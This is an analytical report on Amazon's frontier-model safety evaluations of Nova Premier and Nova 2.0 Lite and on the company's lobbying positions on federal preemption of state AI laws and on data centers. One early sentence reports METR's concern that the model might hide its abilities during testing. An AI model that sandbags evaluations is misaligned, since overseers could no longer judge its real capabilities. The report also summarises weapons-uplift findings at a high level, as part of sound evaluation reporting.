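Amazon staff have published two detailed sets of results. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, was safe to release. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, had given it 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts said it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

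Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon could therefore release the model without breaking its framework, but the result gave little reassurance about the model's refusals.

METR reviewed the tests of Nova Premier's ability to do AI research and agreed that the model was below that threshold. The model's solutions to the research tasks either did not work or were much worse than the reference solutions. METR recommended repeating some tests with the safety filters off, in case the model was hiding its abilities. Amazon's own security teams carried out the hands-on hacking tests.

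The next results, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), were stronger evidence, at least on weapons. Nemesys ran a study for the paper with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but gave a "meaningful performance uplift" in planning radiological attacks. Amazon then added more filters and monitoring, which the framework did not require for a model below the threshold.

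Nova 2.0 Lite also scored 29% on a difficult test of virology laboratory problems, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Making and using a weapon takes much more than troubleshooting experiments, but given this result, Amazon's safety judgment relies heavily on those remaining steps.

The paper describes the hacking threshold inconsistently. At one point it refers to a model that enables a "non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but its conclusion, like the framework, refers to a moderately skilled person. A model would have to be more capable to enable a non-expert to do this, so that wording would make the threshold harder to reach. The inconsistency may be only careless drafting, but an outside regulator would probably insist on one definition.

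### Zapolsky's case for commitments, and the reply

Zapolsky made Amazon's fullest argument for voluntary commitments in a July 2024 post on Amazon's website, a year after the White House meeting. Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Calls for Global Alignment on Responsible AI Policies* identifies him as the author. He called public concerns about generative AI "understandable yet still largely abstract" and praised companies and governments for responding to them together. He wanted all companies that build or use AI to commit to using it responsibly, to be open about how they do so, and to share safety information. He also argued that countries should agree on compatible measures so that protection against risks would not hold back American innovation.

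Zapolsky cited more than 70 responsible AI features, more than 500 papers and blog posts, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training as evidence of progress. These figures measure effort and do not show whether Amazon's models had become safer. He did not argue that commitments made law unnecessary, and Amazon has separately asked for federal legislation.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied on August 1 in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). It welcomed Amazon's watermarks and service cards but argued that promises could not replace law. It reasoned that shareholders usually reward executives for raising profits, not for keeping informal promises, so a company under pressure has a reason to cut corners. The group wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards, with financial penalties for violations. It said companies could help write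 the standards, but independent evaluators should judge compliance, and the government should be able to require changes.

Amazon's later conduct partly answers this objection. It hired outside evaluators although no federal law required it to, and published some unflattering results. But Amazon chose the evaluators, set the thresholds and decided what to release. The center's main point was about who should make the decision when a company's commercial interests conflict with safety, and neither Zapolsky's post nor the framework gives that decision to anyone outside Amazon.

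### Amazon and the calls for a slowdown in 2026

That disagreement became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling on the industry to slow down (李, 2026, *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta said companies should assess and control the risks themselves.

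Amazon responded on September 17. Its spokesperson rejected a choice between progress and safety and told Reuters that there were risks if careful release did not happen "collectively". The company expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections, but it did not join the call for a slowdown. Bloomberg apparently named the spokesperson. A Chinese summary of its report, IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), gives a name that is probably Tom Parnell in English.

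The statement largely repeated what Amazon's framework already required of its own models. Amazon also had financial interests on several sides of the argument. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to 李, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. A slowdown could reduce demand for AWS's computers, though there is no direct evidence that this explains Amazon's position.

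Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued in a blog post on November 23 that safety should come mainly from engineering and that an emergency shutdown should be a last resort, according to Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*. "We've learned that trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions," Garman wrote. He said developers should, for example, never give an AI agent more permissions than the person operating it, and should stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

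## Federal or state rules: what Amazon and Kellogg have asked for, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Amazon explained how it wanted governments to regulate AI, in its blog post on US regulatory leadership, a talk by Zapolsky and testimony by Foster to Canada's Parliament. Kellogg does not appear to have written the post. Over the next two years, as Congress argued about whether to override state AI laws, Amazon said much less in public about what it wanted.

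### The argument of 2024

Amazon began by arguing that laws should target harmful uses of AI, because the same technology can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. At a February 2024 summit held by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, Zapolsky said legislators should identify "the bad thing you're trying to stop" and work backward to a rule, according to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*. He also warned that regulating risks before they exist could block uses of AI that save lives.

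Foster gave examples that month when she testified on Bill C-27, which included a proposed Canadian AI law (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 109*, 2024). The bill's "high impact" category covered AI used by police, and she asked whether that would include autocorrect on a traffic ticket.

Amazon accepted stricter rules for AI that affects people's health, safety or civil rights. Foster suggested that the high-impact category should begin with systems that make "a meaningful decision" affecting someone's human rights, health or safety. She wanted to keep the category narrow because, she said, some risk assessments cost millions of dollars and very high-risk systems would probably need an outside audit too.

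Foster thought existing regulators should do most of this work, since Health Canada already understands medical risks and the financial regulator understands banks. She called a single law for every use of AI "a bit of a fool's errand", but expected Canada would need a backstop law to fill the gaps. Amazon's blog post recommended the same sector-by-sector approach for the United States, and named Japan, Britain and Australia as countries that shared it.

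Amazon argued that the federal government was "the appropriate lead on AI". State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, and the company wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules. Federal leadership is hard to reconcile with regulating by sector, because states are the main regulators of some industries, such as insurance. Amazon did not say whether the federal government should take over AI rules in those industries.

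Foster also objected to the Canadian bill's criminal penalties and to the idea of a public registry of AI models. When Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, asked whether Parliament needed to act quickly, Meta's witness said yes. Foster replied that the law would not much change how AWS approached responsible AI and might divert resources to compliance, though she said this was not a reason to avoid legislating.

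Another member, Brian Masse, said Canadians were being asked to trust either the legislation or the companies. He cited a European privacy fine of almost $900 million against Amazon. Foster answered that she represented AWS and did not know the details of the case. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

### An example: a hiring tool sold in several states

Suppose a company sells employers in several states a tool that ranks job applicants. Amazon's approach would treat the tool as high-risk because it affects people's civil rights. Foster's example of a low-risk use was video software for a job interview, which may use AI to find a face and blur the background.

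She also wanted the law to separate the duties of developers from those of "deployers", the organizations that use a system. She said AWS tells customers which uses it recommends for each model, but only testing with the customer's own data can show whether the model suits a particular job. Under this approach, the employer using the hiring tool would bear much of the responsibility. This division of duties favors AWS, which mostly sells models and computing to others, and resembles Punke's 2019 guidelines on facial recognition.

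Differing state laws would complicate the sale. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a June 2025 article critical of the industry, compares two of them. Colorado's AI law required companies to keep hiring data to prove they had not discriminated, while California's privacy law let people have their data deleted. California allows companies to keep data that another law requires them to keep, which addresses the apparent conflict between the two.

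The seller could therefore comply with both laws, but it would have to pay lawyers and engineers to make sure it did. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of preemption, told Obsolete's writer that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. He did not give an example of two laws that required opposite things.

A federal standard for hiring tools would reduce the seller's costs and still protect applicants. Preemption without a standard would reduce costs even more, but it would leave applicants protected only by general anti-discrimination laws. Much of the later argument was about the difference between these two approaches.

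### Amazon and the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

In March 2025, companies sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal preemption. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly ask for preemption, according to Obsolete. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, Amazon mainly asked for faster approval of nuclear power and transmission projects, international standards, worker training and more use of AI by federal agencies.

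The trade association TechNet, whose members include Amazon, went further and suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. But Anthropic was also a member, and its chief executive publicly opposed the broader moratorium that Congress considered that year.

In June, Schmidt, the security chief, opposed regulation more broadly than Zapolsky and Foster, who had both accepted that governments should regulate high-risk uses. He said regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress" in an interview reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). He preferred to let industry work out the right standards, guided by its customers. He may have been thinking mainly of security standards, and the published part of the interview does not mention the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress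 was then debating.

That moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI, without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed it in May as part of the budget bill. In the Senate, its supporters tied it to $500 million in broadband grants and eventually shortened it from ten years to five, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The Financial Times reported on June 18 that tech companies' lobbyists had been urging the Senate to pass the ten-year version, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which names Amazon and Google as the companies behind the effort. Chip Pickering, head of the trade association INCOMPAS, was the campaign's public face. Amazon's cloud division had joined INCOMPAS's AI lobbying group earlier that year, according to Harici's *Big Tech lobbies for a 10-year ban on state-level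 AI regulations*.

AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* attributes the lobbying to the trade association INCOMPAS, acting for its members, and adds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would not comment. This is fairly good evidence that Amazon supported the moratorium or was content to let INCOMPAS pursue it, but it is not clear whether Amazon's own lobbyists asked for it.

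After the vote, an Amazon spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that federal rules would "establish consistent standards" and that the company would keep working with federal and state legislators. The remark appears in a summary by NAM, the manufacturers' trade association, which had supported the moratorium on state AI laws. Amazon repeated the phrase "consistent standards" when it welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan that summer, but it did not ask for preemption in either statement.

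Amazon spent $17.89 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and $4.38 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026). These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as drones and air cargo, so they don't show how much Amazon spent lobbying on AI rules.

### The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defense bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. A year later, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

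The most detailed proposal came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not preempt state laws on the use or deployment of AI.

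On that reading, the draft would do little to help the seller of the hiring tool, who would still face different hiring rules in different states. But some safety groups told Roll Call that the draft would preempt state law more broadly than its sponsors said.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, the draft includes federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks explaining how they judge "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also need outside safety audits twice a year, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026).

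Amazon is far above the revenue threshold and already publishes a safety framework. Mandatory audits would be a bigger change, because Amazon's framework lets the company decide when to bring in outside evaluators.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new federal standards. California's SB 53 sets transparency rules for frontier developers and protects whistleblowers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 required safety testing and risk assessments. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

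Amazon does not appear to have taken a public position on the December 2025 order, the Obernolte-Trahan draft or any of the three state laws. ITI praised the draft and said it looked forward to working with Congress on preemption, but neither its statement nor TechNet's 2025 request necessarily reflects Amazon's position.

The White House also sought a deal, offering to support federal online safety laws, including age checks, in exchange for preemption of state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, June 2026).

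### The case against preemption and industry's reply

The main argument for state laws is that states often act when Congress doesn't. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote an earlier AI safety bill, pointed out that California passed a data privacy law in 2018 and that Congress still hadn't passed a national one six years later. He accused some companies of telling states to leave an issue to Congress and then making it impossible for Congress to act. Reuters' 2021 investigation of Amazon's lobbying on state privacy bills somewhat supports that accusation, at least regarding Amazon's dealings with states.

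A second objection is that preemption can leave a regulatory gap. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) compares the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That act stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, a narrow area that Congress had decided to leave to competition. States could still license pilots, control building near airports and decide who paid for damaged luggage. The AI moratorium would have removed a much wider range of laws before anyone knew which ones would be needed.

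Bullock thinks the federal government should ideally lead on frontier AI development, because it is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He accepts preemption of state laws, but only on the issues that the replacement federal policy covers. For example, a federal whistleblower law could replace state whistleblower laws, but it would not justify canceling state rules on self-driving cars.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a similar condition in 2025. He sympathized with companies that wanted simpler rules but called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a clear federal plan, a moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has not said publicly whether it would accept preemption on those terms.

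Industry representatives reply that waiting has drawbacks too. NAM told the Senate that 50 sets of "conflicting, and potentially stifling" laws would hold back manufacturers, and Pickering argued that one national approach would help the United States compete with China. Bullock partly agrees, because early laws can lock in bad rules. But he says that the state laws in effect when he wrote put little burden on AI companies, and that most state AI bills never pass. This weakens the case for urgent preemption, though laws passed since then could change that.

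The June 2026 draft answers the objection about a gap better than the 2025 moratorium did, but critics still opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the present minimum into a "federal ceiling", preventing states from responding to new harms. The Democratic leaders of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile parts separately.

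Amazon's 2024 argument fits Bullock's approach fairly well, because the company asked for "robust and consistent" federal policies and accepted rules for high-risk uses. The 2025 moratorium would not have created any of those policies. If Amazon lobbied for it, the company was willing to give up state rules before getting the federal ones it had said it wanted.

### Kellogg's speech on data centers

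Kellogg had at least one public occasion to discuss AI rules in 2026. Besides the panel on power grids at the CES trade show, he was scheduled to join a January 7 panel with a European Union official and several technology executives. CES's *The New Renaissance* describes that panel's subject as AI and innovation, "from governance to global competition". No record of what he said on either panel has turned up.

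Kellogg was much clearer about what he wanted from Congress in his July 24 speech, asking it to speed up permits, help modernize the grid and provide "regulatory certainty". He said that about 70% of US transmission lines are more than 25 years old and that new ones wait years for approval. He also argued against moratoriums on building data centers, saying that they don't lower electricity bills, strengthen the grid or create jobs.

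In the speech, "regulatory certainty" always appears alongside permits and the grid, which suggests it isn't a request for preemption of state AI laws. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) explains that data center developers want to understand the permitting process and have realistic timelines. It counted more than 300 state bills affecting data centers in the first part of 2026. Kellogg asked only for faster data center permits, while business groups had asked the White House in 2025 for both faster permits and preemption of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025).

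**Electricity bills.** Kellogg said Amazon pays the full cost of its electricity and is committed to keeping its data centers from raising consumers' bills. He cited expected savings of $2 billion over two decades for customers of Entergy Mississippi and $1 billion over 15 years for customers of NIPSCO, an Indiana utility. Both figures are forecasts, so they don't show that bills have fallen. Amazon says its long-term contracts with utilities include minimum charges and financial guarantees, which should keep other customers from paying for equipment built for Amazon.

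Large new users can also raise the price of electricity on a shared market, so those contracts don't settle the question. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, missed its reliability targets and reached its price cap, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 07.28.2026* (2026). The update links the resulting market reforms to data center growth but does not show how much of the problem Amazon caused. A household could pay more because of that growth even if Amazon paid every bill it received.

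Kellogg promised 500 skilled jobs from a $10 billion investment in Richmond County, North Carolina, and more than 400 direct jobs from another $10 billion in Montgomery County, Missouri. Amazon would be investing $20 million to $25 million per job. He also expected thousands of jobs in construction and at suppliers, but many construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. For a rural county, the tax revenue may matter more than the permanent jobs.

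**Water.** Kellogg said Amazon's data centers use water for cooling during at most 2% of the year in Indiana and at most 4% in Virginia. These percentages don't measure how much water the data centers use. In 2026, Amazon published a total for the first time, 2.5 billion gallons for its data centers in 2025, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 06.30.2026* (2026).

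Kellogg was right that a moratorium on building data centers doesn't lower bills by itself, but supporters of moratoriums usually want time to write rules. Montgomery County, Maryland, for instance, approved an 18-month moratorium on permits for large data centers while it worked on longer-term regulations. S&P Global cites a July 2026 count of 54 local moratoriums and reports that at least 15 states have considered statewide ones. Some Republicans also supported the idea. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed a halt until the state passed new requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*.

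Amazon has also faced objections to its own projects. In Missouri, it promised $7 million for the community around its planned data center "amid local opposition", according to a June 2026 headline listed by George Mason University. Kellogg told the conference that the money reflected needs the company had heard about from local people, but he did not mention the opposition.
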